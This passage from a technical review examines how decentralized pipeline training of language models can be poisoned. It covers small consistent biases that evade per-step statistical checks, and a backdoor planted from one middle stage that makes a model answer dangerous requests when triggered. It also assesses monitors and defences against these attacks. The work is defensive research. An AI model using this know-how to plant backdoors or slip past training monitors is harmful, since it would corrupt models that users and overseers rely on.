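| The correct output for another text | Untouched | It has the same distribution as honest output |
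| A backdoor | Untouched by the theorem | The theorem limits only the gradient of the ordinary loss |
| False parameter gradients during averaging | Untouched | The tests read only signals between stages |
| Any attack by a majority of a stage's workers | Untouched | The attackers can trigger the exception for natural changes |

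## Can perturbations inside normal statistics still steer training?

The bounds in the previous section limit how much a worker can change one signal. But training adds up thousands of updates, so a change too small to detect in one step can still matter if it points the same way every time. In data-parallel training, researchers have used such changes to ruin models while passing every per-step check. Most of the reasoning also applies to pipelines, although the one adaptive attack that SENTINEL's designers tried was much cruder than these.

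### How a small bias adds up

Suppose honest workers' values for some number vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and a dishonest worker adds 0.2 to its value at every step. Nobody could spot this in a single step, because honest values differ from each other by far more. Over T steps the bias adds up to 0.2T, while the random parts partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only as √T.

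| Steps | Total bias | Typical size of the summed noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 225 | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 50 | 10 |

After 225 steps, the bias has moved the sum by 45, or three standard errors. An honest worker's sum would be that far off only about once in 370 tries. A verifier that kept a running sum would have good reason to suspect this worker, but one that checked each step separately would not. Even if the worker added 0.2 standard deviations to all 1,024 coordinates of a token's activation, the mean absolute difference from the reference would rise by only about 2%, and SENTINEL's main set-up allows 15%.

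In plain gradient descent, a model's weights also keep a running sum, because the total change in a weight is the sum of its gradients times the learning rate. If two of eight replicas add 0.2 to a gradient, the average gradient has a bias of 0.05. Averaging also reduces the noise by a factor of √8, so the ratio of bias to noise falls only from 0.2 to 0.14.

This ratio matters most for AdamW, which divides each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradient. Dolatabadi and colleagues started their runs with a learning rate of 0.0006. If that rate stayed constant for the 4,000 steps after the warm-up, the bias would push a weight by about 0.34, while noise would move it by about 0.04. Language models often start with weights of around 0.02, so the bias would move a weight by about 17 times its typical starting size if nothing opposed it.

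Honest gradients oppose a constant bias because they grow as a weight moves away from its best value, pulling it back. If moving the weight a distance w from that value raises the loss by μw²/2, where μ is the curvature, then the honest gradient is μw. A constant bias b can therefore push the weight only to w = b/μ, which raises the loss by b²/(2μ). With b = 0.05 and μ = 1, the weight moves by 0.05 and the loss rises by about 0.001. With μ = 0.001, the weight could move by 50 and the loss could rise by 1.25. Small biases are therefore most dangerous in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and large neural networks have many such directions.

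### From large outliers to small shifts

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything. Early defences against Byzantine participants in data-parallel training looked for gradients far from the others, which can miss a large change to one coordinate. In 2018, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* proposed Bulyan, which reduces the possible change on each coordinate to the order of 1/√d for a model with d parameters. Changes this small can still add up across coordinates. In a model with a million parameters, a shift of 1/1,000 on every coordinate has a total length of 1.

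A year later, *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small shifts to many parameters could defeat Bulyan and the other leading defences. The malicious workers all shifted their results in the same way, by an amount within the normal spread of honest results. They didn't need to see anyone else's data, because they could estimate that spread well enough from their own.

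In one experiment, a fifth of the workers did this while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack.

| Averaging rule | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the shift with honest results. The robust rules select values near the middle, where the attackers' values were. Krum did worst because it adopts a single worker's result. Any honest worker's result is far from the average on at least a few of a million parameters, so a result that is slightly wrong everywhere can look more central than an honest one. Plain averaging is still not a defence, since one worker can ruin it by sending enormous numbers.

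Noisier tasks were also easier to attack. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on handwritten digits, but from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They explain that honest workers disagree more on the harder task, so attackers can make larger changes without standing out. Language models may be vulnerable for the same reason, because their activations and gradients vary greatly from text to text.

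Attacks are also more harmful when they are consistent over time. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out from one round to the next, and that a consistent attack did much more damage, even without knowledge of the defence.

### Why a defence needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that this weakness affects every defence that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, including Krum, Bulyan and the median.

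Suppose 100 workers report the slope of the loss for one weight. In the first run, everyone is honest but the data are noisy. Each report has a 10% chance of being 10 and is otherwise 0, so the true slope is 1. In the second run, the true slope is 0. Ninety honest workers always report 0, and ten attackers always report 10.

In both runs, the server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s at every step. If it ignores which worker sent each value, it has to treat the two runs alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them however long it trains. Keeping a record of each worker's values lets it distinguish the runs within a few steps, because in the first run the 10s come from different workers each time, and the chance that a particular honest worker reports 10 five times in a row is 1 in 100,000.

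The theorem states that for some problems, the loss of a memoryless method stays above the minimum by at least an amount of the order of

δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ is again the curvature. This has the same form as the b²/(2μ) above, with a bias of about √δ σ. In the example, √δ σ is √0.1 × 3, or about 0.95, close to the actual difference of 1 between the two slopes. The bound also grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero.

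Records help only if each identifier stays with the same participant. If attackers could swap identifiers with honest workers at every step, even a server with complete records could not tell the two runs apart. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no method can converge in that case, and suggest registering participants in advance. An attacker who can rejoin a volunteer run under a new identifier has a similar but weaker advantage.

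Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a moving average of its own gradients instead of the latest one, which reduces the noise in honest workers' gradients but leaves a constant bias unchanged. With a weight of 0.99 on the past average, an honest spread of 1 shrinks to about 0.07. A bias of 0.2, originally a fifth of the spread, is then nearly three times the spread, and an ordinary outlier test can find it.

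*Centred clipping* limits each worker's influence without banning any workers. The server measures how far each worker's message is from the previous round's result and shortens the difference to a radius τ if it is larger. With eight workers, a single worker can then move the average by at most τ/8. Clipping alone did not stop the attack of Baruch and colleagues, because a small bias stays within the radius and passes through unchanged. When momentum was added, training on CIFAR-10 came very close to the unattacked result, although 5 of the 25 workers were malicious. The robustness proof for clipping covers only up to 10% malicious workers.

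### Adding up each worker's deviations

The server can add up gradients over time itself instead of relying on workers to send averages. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, SafeguardSGD, which sums each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. For each window, the server finds a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half the workers, then removes any worker whose sum is too far from that one. Comparing workers cancels out whatever their gradients share, including the true gradient of the loss. Over T steps, the distance between two honest workers' sums grows roughly as √T, while the effect of a constant bias grows as T.

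A test of the safeguard used ten workers, four of them malicious, and a more accurate CIFAR-10 model that reached 91.7% without attackers. Against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, the safeguard kept accuracy at about 92%, while four earlier defences ended between 21% and 33%. It didn't catch workers that sent old gradients or trained on wrong labels, but these did no noticeable harm.

An attacker can still steer training by staying below the safeguard's limit, but that limit grows only as √T over a window of T steps, so the average bias per step must shrink as the window gets longer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the remaining influence has little effect on how fast training reaches an approximate local minimum. Their proof assumes bounded noise and fixed worker identities, and in practice they needed a trial run on an honest worker to set the limits.

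A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, works without fixed windows. Engineers have long used it to notice when a production process slowly goes out of adjustment. For each worker, the verifier computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the worker's latest deviation in the suspected direction, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for harmless differences. With k = 0.1, an honest worker's total keeps falling back to zero, but a bias of 0.2 makes it rise by 0.1 per step on average.

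If the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step, an alarm at S = 30 would catch this bias after about 260 steps on average. It would also flag each honest worker about once every 25,000 steps, which means a false alarm about every 200 steps in a grid of 128 workers. Raising the alarm level to 60 roughly doubles the detection time, to 560 steps, but reduces false alarms to about one per worker every 10 million steps.

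### What if the verifier doesn't know the direction?

These figures assume that the verifier knows which way the attacker is pushing. Usually it doesn't. Suppose a worker sends vectors of 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and adds a push of length 0.2 in an unknown direction. The verifier can add up the worker's deviations from the reference and measure the squared length of the total, divided by the number of steps. For an honest worker this averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. The push adds 0.04 per step, so it takes

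3 × 45 / 0.04 ≈ 3,400 steps

to reach three standard deviations, 15 times as long as for a known direction. A better formula would not help much, because Li and Neykov's limit on detecting shifts in unknown directions grows with the number of coordinates in the same way. The standard SENTINEL experiments ran for only 4,000 steps after the warm-up, so even a good cumulative test would have caught such an attacker only near the end.

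Detection time depends heavily on the form of the push. If the push affects only one coordinate, the verifier can test each coordinate separately. Allowing for 1,024 chances of a false alarm requires a stricter limit of about 4.7 standard errors, but the verifier would still detect the push in about 550 steps. If the worker adds 0.2 to every coordinate, the push has a total length of 6.4 and four steps are enough. Broad shifts like those of Baruch and colleagues should therefore be much easier for a verifier with a memory to catch, although real coordinates are correlated, which makes honest totals vary more than in this model.

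A running total for a whole SENTINEL activation takes about 50 megabytes per worker. To save storage, the verifier could project the activation onto 100 secret random directions and store only the total along each one. In the 1,024-coordinate example, this would raise the detection time from 3,400 steps to about 11,000, because 100 directions capture only about a tenth of the push's squared length.

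The directions have to stay secret, because a worker that knew them could push at right angles to all of them and never raise an alarm. Secrecy may weaken over time, since attackers learn something about what the verifier measures from every ban. The verifier can replace its directions, but then it has to restart the totals. Tracking every coordinate avoids this problem because it leaves no unmonitored direction in which to hide a constant push.

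### Which of these results apply to pipelines?

SENTINEL mostly stores what a stage's signals normally look like, using a moving average that combines all replicas. For each worker, it stores only recent violations and whether the worker has been banned. A worker that never crosses a threshold therefore leaves no individual record, even if its small deviations all point the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly, because SENTINEL tracks individual workers once it flags them. But below the threshold it treats workers as interchangeable, which is the weakness the theorem describes.

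A verifier could fix this by keeping a total for each sender. Subtracting the average total of the other replicas would remove the drift that training causes in every replica. This would also work with SWARM's separate trainers. If each of 32 trainers sees a different part of a worker's traffic, they can add their totals together in the shared directory.

Worker momentum is harder to adapt. Replicas can still use it when they average parameter gradients, but a worker can't send the next stage a moving average of its activations, because the next stage needs the activation for the current text.

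Cumulative tests on parameter gradients are also much less useful in a pipeline. Suppose a malicious worker at stage 3 adds a bias to the gradients it sends back. In a fixed grid, one honest replica of stage 2 receives all of them, so a safeguard at the averaging step would wrongly flag that replica. With random routing, every replica of stage 2 receives about the same share, so they all develop the same bias and comparing them reveals nothing. The verifier therefore has to test signals at the stage boundary, where it can identify the sender.

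It is also less clear how much damage a constant bias does. Suppose a layer at the end of stage 2 multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. An activation gradient g gives the parameter gradient gxᵀ, so adding a bias b to g changes the parameter gradient by bxᵀ. Averaged over many texts, this change is b times the average of xᵀ. If x averaged zero, the changes would cancel out. Some coordinates of real activations have averages far from zero, so part of the effect should remain, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

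A bias in the activations has a more complicated effect. The next stage uses the false activation without first averaging it with those from honest participants, and each later stage then computes a gradient for a slightly wrong input. Whether these errors add up depends on how the later stages respond to different texts. The data-parallel results show that small biases can be dangerous, but they don't show how far someone could steer a model through its activations.

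Cumulative tests detect only changes in a worker's average output, so they would miss mirrored activations and swapped sequences, which do not change the average. They also add up small differences between honest workers. A volunteer whose outputs differ by 0.01 standard deviations, perhaps because its weights are slightly out of date, would reach three standard errors after 90,000 steps. The allowance k prevents this, but it also lets an attacker add a bias of the same size. At best, cumulative testing reduces the permitted bias to about the size of the lasting differences between honest workers.

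Clipping would limit a single false activation gradient without accusing anyone, but it works poorly for activations. In the 1,024-coordinate example, a typical honest vector lies 32 from the reference, and the difference between the two contains everything specific to the text. A clipping radius much smaller than 32 would erase part of this information for everyone, while a larger one would let an attacker replace all of it. The verifier could instead clip each coordinate separately, with wide limits for massive activations. This would stop extreme values but not a small constant bias.

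### Did SENTINEL pass an adaptive test?

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how SENTINEL works. The malicious workers, a quarter of those at each attacked stage, keep a moving average of their own past signals with the same weights as the verifier's. After a while, they replace their real outputs with an old value of that average, shifted towards a fixed target and with random noise added.

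| Signals attacked | F1 | Loss with checks | Loss without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 100% | 3.835 | 7.776 |
| Gradients | 100% | 3.818 | 7.777 |

SENTINEL detected every attacker and flagged no honest workers. The researchers explain that each attacker's average reflects only part of the traffic that determines the true reference. They conclude that SENTINEL resists attackers who know the defence, but results from one kind of attacker are too little evidence for that conclusion.

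The losses without checks almost equal the 7.778 that the same model reached when workers sent random numbers as activations, which suggests that this attacker was not subtle. A moving average contains almost no information about the current text, so sending one destroys the text's representation even without any drift towards a target.

It should also be easy to detect. In the 1,024-coordinate example, an honest activation has a mean absolute difference of about 0.80 from the reference. A worker's own moving average would differ by only about 0.2, because averaging removes most of the variation between texts, and SENTINEL also flags unusually small differences. The added noise and drift would increase the difference, but nothing suggests that the attackers adjusted them to match the difference of an honest activation.

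Although the work of Baruch and colleagues inspired the paper's "invisible noise" attack, the attack doesn't fill this gap because it draws new random noise at every step, so the changes tend to cancel out instead of adding up. The closest test was probably the constant offset on compressed activations, where SENTINEL missed a quarter of the attackers. The undetected gradient sign attacks are also concerning because they did lasting harm even though they weren't adapted to the thresholds.

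Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested their safeguard against an attack designed to do as much damage as possible without triggering it. They tried the attack at two strengths, and the weaker version did more harm on both image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the safeguard caught some of the attackers at the higher strength, and accuracy stayed normal. At the lower strength, it caught none, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3%. Testing only the stronger attack on CIFAR-10 would have missed this loss. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, accuracy was 65% at the higher strength and 60% at the lower one, compared with 66% to 69% under the simpler attacks.

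A fair adaptive test of SENTINEL would similarly vary the strength of an attack and look for the greatest harm that goes undetected. F1 can't measure this, because a detector can catch every strong attacker and still miss a weaker one that stays below the threshold. The simulated attackers should know all four tests and the upper and lower limits of each, and be able to coordinate. The test should also include attackers with a specific goal, who could change what a model does in particular situations without noticeably raising its average loss.

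Such a test would need long runs. A bias that takes thousands of steps to stand out from the noise may also take thousands of steps to do visible damage, and public training runs last much longer than the 5,000 steps of most SENTINEL experiments. Researchers could start with a model small enough to repeat each run with several seeds and measure differences in loss of less than 0.01.

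## Would these checks notice a backdoor?

The attacks in the previous sections change what a worker sends on ordinary text. A backdoor can leave that text almost untouched, because it sits in a stage's weights and changes the output substantially only when the input contains the trigger. On average, the altered weights change the stage's output by

(1 − p) × (change on ordinary text) + p × (change on text with the trigger)

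where p is the share of training text that contains the trigger. A participant who holds a middle stage can't add triggers to the text, so p is normally zero or close to it. That leaves only the change on ordinary text for a verifier to measure, and the attacker has every reason to keep it small. Watching the loss doesn't help either, because the loss also depends only on ordinary text.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

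Ersoy and colleagues split a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four stages, with one participant per stage, and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The participant holding the second stage gradually altered that stage's weights during the run, without being able to read the prompts or the model's answers. The validation loss barely changed.

The researchers then gave the finished model dangerous requests and used another language model to judge the answers. About 80% of the answers were safe without the trigger, roughly the same as after clean fine-tuning, but only 6% were safe with it. An owner who tested the model's safety on dangerous requests without the trigger would therefore have found nothing unusual. Further safety training didn't remove the backdoor, which still worked for about 60% of the requests.

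Earlier evidence pointed the other way. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) found split learning highly resistant to backdoors planted by the server. That attacker had to use a substitute for the clients' layers, whereas everyone in an open fine-tuning run can have a copy of the base model, including the layers that other participants will hold. This probably explains much of the difference in results, and it suggests that planting a backdoor from one stage would be harder when a model is trained from scratch.

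The experiment covers one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and an attacker who knows in advance which layers it will hold. Ersoy and colleagues ran no statistical checks on the traffic and left defences to future work. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL doesn't address, because they designed it to stop attackers from disrupting training. Any judgement about whether the tests in the earlier sections would work here therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

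### What would the tests measure during training?

The altered stage still runs real layers on real input, so its activations should have ordinary norms and ranges. Tests that compare them with a reference have a better chance of detecting the backdoor, because new weights shift the outputs at least slightly. However, the reference also changes, which can make a small shift hard to distinguish from normal variation.

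Ersoy and colleagues don't report how much the activations changed, so suppose for illustration that the whole alteration shifts every coordinate by half a standard deviation on ordinary text, and that the attacker spreads it evenly over 500 steps. SENTINEL's activation reference is about 10 steps old on average, so it trails the shift by 0.01 standard deviations. If the coordinates are normally distributed, this raises the mean absolute difference by about 0.005%. Even if the attacker made the whole change at once, the score would rise by about 12%, still within the 15% minimum distance in SENTINEL's main set-up.

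The sliced Wasserstein and Mahalanobis distances might be more sensitive to the form of the shift, but they have the same problem if their reference keeps moving. The coordinator has the base model, so it could avoid this by recording activations on a trusted machine before any volunteer joins and using them as a fixed reference. But fine-tuning is meant to change the model, so an honest stage would also move away from a fixed reference.

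Gradient tests have even less to detect, because the altered stage can return the true derivatives of the function it computes and so pass a finite-difference test. Detectors from split learning are designed to detect a server that has replaced the training task, but the gradients in this attack come from the real task.

### One worker per stage

Fine-tuning a small model may need only one worker per stage, as in this experiment, and several parts of SENTINEL then stop working as intended. The verifier has no replicas to help it tell an attack from the normal effects of training. The fine-tuning run lasted 750 steps, so it would have ended during the 1,000-step warm-up used in SENTINEL's main experiments.

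If a stage has only one worker, a single alarm flags more than half of its workers, so the exception for natural changes would make the verifier treat every alarm as a normal effect of training. The published pseudocode would still eventually ban the worker, but that would leave nobody to run the stage.

Replicas would make this attack harder. If eight workers each hold a copy of the same stage and average only their parameter gradients, a worker that secretly changes its own weights doesn't change the other workers' weights. The coordinator could send the same input to two replicas and compare the outputs, or take the final weights from a worker it trusts. To spread the backdoor, the attacker would have to put it into its parameter gradients, where averaging divides its effect by eight. The attacker could send a larger gradient to compensate, but a norm bound would limit the gradient's size.

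### Norm bounds and added noise

Researchers in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and share the results, have long used norm bounds to limit backdoors. The closest measured evidence for the pipeline setting comes from *VFLIP*, which studies vertical federated learning. In this variant, each participant holds different information about the same examples, such as one part of every image. The participant turns its part into a vector, called an embedding, and sends it to a server that holds the labels and the final layers.

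The experiments compare several defences, including DP-SGD, a method from privacy research that shortens long gradients and then adds random noise. The length limit is based on the median length of ordinary gradients. In the results below, one of four participants is malicious, and the task is to classify CIFAR-10 images. The success rate is how often the model assigns an image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

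| Attack | Attacker knows the labels | Success with no defence | With DP-SGD | With VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the images | No | 30.6% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Trigger in the images | Yes | 97.5% | 100.0% | 5.5% |
| Trigger in the embeddings | No | 87.0% | 20.4% | 3.2% |
| Trigger in the embeddings | Yes | 99.8% | 64.1% | 2.8% |

DP-SGD helped against triggers in the embeddings but not against triggers in the images. It also helped less when attackers knew the labels, but those attackers had a poisoning budget of 50% instead of 10%, so knowledge of the labels may not be the only reason. No run used DP-SGD's length limit without its noise, so their effects are hard to separate.

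Limiting gradient length can reduce the influence of a few unusual examples. It helps much less if poisoned examples are common, since their gradients may then be no longer than those of clean examples. In the pipeline attack, the attacker edits its own weights directly, so a norm bound on the signals between stages has no gradients from poisoned examples to limit.

The coordinator could instead limit how far a stage's weights move between two saved copies of the model. This would stop a crude edit. But the limit has to allow for honest fine-tuning, and training a backdoor is also fine-tuning, so it may not move the weights any further.

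### Inspecting weights instead of signals

A more detailed check of the weights has worked well in split learning. In *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), clients hold the first and last layers of a network and take turns training, while a server holds the middle layers. A malicious client trains on images with a trigger and false labels, and its gradients change the server's layers as well as its own.

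After each client's turn, the server compares the latest change in its own layers with the changes from the other recent turns. One test applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns in the weight changes from fine detail, and measures distances between the broad patterns. The other measures how sharply the weights change direction. With ten clients, the server accepts a change only if it is among the six most ordinary on both tests. Otherwise, the server restores the latest version that passed. It doesn't ban the client, which can try again in the next round.

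Two of the ten clients were malicious in the main experiments.

| Dataset and trigger | Backdoor success, no defence | With SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | With SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, coloured rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, cars against stripes | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| MNIST, white rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100, coloured rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |

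Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained their backdoor to look ordinary on one of the two tests. SafeSplit still reduced the success rate to zero. But the server must discard some honest work, since at most six of any ten changes can pass, even if all ten clients are honest. This may partly explain the drop of about four percentage points in the second row.

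SafeSplit defends a server against malicious clients. In its ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10, the server holds 99.9% of the weights, so a client can hardly plant a backdoor without changing the server's weights. In a pipeline, the attacker and defender swap places. In the experiment of Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker holds the middle layers and changes only those. The neighbouring stages receive gradients from ordinary text, and their own weights should change in ordinary ways. Rieger and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious servers from their study, and a malicious middle stage is the pipeline equivalent of a malicious server.

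A coordinator that regularly collects each stage's weights could run SafeSplit's tests on them. But if each stage has only one worker, every change to that stage comes from the same worker, so the tests have no honest majority from which to establish what is normal.

*ZORRO* (2025) has clients check their own updates for signs of a backdoor. Each client then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran the check correctly without revealing its weights. The check doesn't require any particular share of clients to be honest, so it might suit a stage with a single worker. But ZORRO's clients hold only the input and output layers. A pipeline worker may hold a quarter of a language model, and proving that it ran the check on that many weights would take much more computation.

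### Looking for poisoned embeddings

*SecureSplit* inspects the signals themselves, so it is closer to the tests between pipeline stages. In each training round, the server reduces every example's embedding to two numbers, then expands these in a way that exaggerates differences. It finds the median of the results and draws a boundary that contains at least half of them. It then widens the boundary, more so when the embeddings vary little, and discards any embeddings that are still outside.

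One attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 76% of the time without a defence when one of four participants was malicious and 1% of the embeddings were poisoned. SecureSplit reduced this to 6%. The robust averaging rules did much worse, with 48% for a version of Krum and 57% for the trimmed mean. VFLIP reduced the success rate to 17%, but its developers report about 3% against the same attack, so the results depend on the set-up. When three of eight participants were malicious, an attack designed to evade SecureSplit succeeded 14% of the time against it and 97% of the time without a defence.

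This method needs a minority of poisoned embeddings that differ from the rest. Something similar might work if a participant slipped triggers into a pipeline's training text and the verifier scored each sequence separately. SENTINEL averages over a batch of 12 sequences, so one strange sequence would raise the mean absolute difference by only a twelfth as much as it would if scored alone. But in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, there is no poisoned group during training. All the malicious worker's activations come from the same altered weights, so a filter has no odd minority to separate from the rest.

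VFLIP works after training, when people use the model and triggers do appear. It trains a small network to predict each participant's embedding from another participant's embedding of the same example. If most of the predictions for an embedding are badly wrong, the server discards it and reconstructs it from the others. Across the experiments, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 84.4% to 7.6%. With one attacker among four participants, the defense lowered accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

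The method relies on a side effect of the attack. The attacker can't change the server's labels, so during training it adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to its chosen class. When it later adds the trigger to other examples, its embedding no longer fits those of the honest participants. VFLIP also tests an attacker who sometimes adds the trigger to other classes during training, to teach the prediction network to accept it. This raised the success rate slightly but weakened the backdoor itself.

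A pipeline produces only one embedding of a text at each stage, but the owner of the finished model could create a second for comparison by running the base model's version of a suspect stage on the same input. Fine-tuning should make the two outputs differ a little on most prompts, and a trigger might make them differ much more. With four equal stages, checking one this way would add about 25% to the compute used to process a prompt. Nobody seems to have tried this on a pipeline backdoor, and it would fail if the trigger could alter the answer with only a small change in the activations.

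### Searching for the trigger

The owner could also try to find the trigger before releasing the model. Llama 3's vocabulary is small enough to test every token as a trigger on a few dangerous requests. But there are about 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens.

Some defences for image models recover the trigger by gradually adjusting pixels. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that text has no equivalent. In the paper's setting, participants each fine-tune a whole model and exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Many existing detectors don't apply even there, because a participant receives adapters only from its neighbours and can't compare them with everyone else's. A pipeline stage has even less to inspect, since its neighbours send it no weights.

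### Auditing the weight updates

A backdoor that leaves the signals looking normal must still change the weights in a way that honest training wouldn't, so an auditor can check for one by repeating some of the training steps. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, for trainers who take turns updating a whole model. They relied partly on absorption, the tendency of a backdoor to fade as honest trainers keep updating the weights.

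They simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, with a small image classifier. With absorption alone, the backdoor ended with a success rate of 99.5%. They then audited 10% of the steps, assuming that an audit detects a malicious update 90% of the time. Each time an audit caught a trainer, they reduced its chance of being chosen again. The success rate fell to 7.2%, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. The audits added less than 3% to the running time, because the method they were modelled on takes 30% as long as the training step it checks.

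Absorption should be weaker in a pipeline with one worker per stage, because no honest participant updates the malicious worker's layers. Seddik and colleagues also assume that trainers don't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could plant the backdoor in the last few steps, leaving no time for it to fade.

The audits themselves would carry over better. For a chosen step, the auditor needs the stage's weights before and after the update, the activation that entered the stage and the gradient that came back. It can then recompute the update and look for a change that the gradient doesn't explain. With the same audit rates, each step in which the worker tampers with its weights has a 9% chance of exposing it. Over 20 such steps, the chance of at least one detection is

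1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%

The auditor must also prevent the worker from changing its weights between audited steps. The worker could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights after every update, before it learns which steps the auditor will check. Each audit would then start from the weights that match the previous fingerprint. Duplicating a stage's computation, as Lu and colleagues propose, also doesn't catch a backdoor if the checker copies its weights from the worker it is checking, because both machines would produce the same output from the same altered weights.

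Moving the weights is the main practical obstacle. A quarter of a model with a billion parameters takes about 1 gigabyte at 32-bit precision, and the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight bring this to 3 gigabytes. Sending that much for every tenth step would be slow on a home internet connection. A trusted worker could avoid most of the transfers by following the stage from the beginning and computing every update itself, but it would then be repeating all of the volunteer's work.
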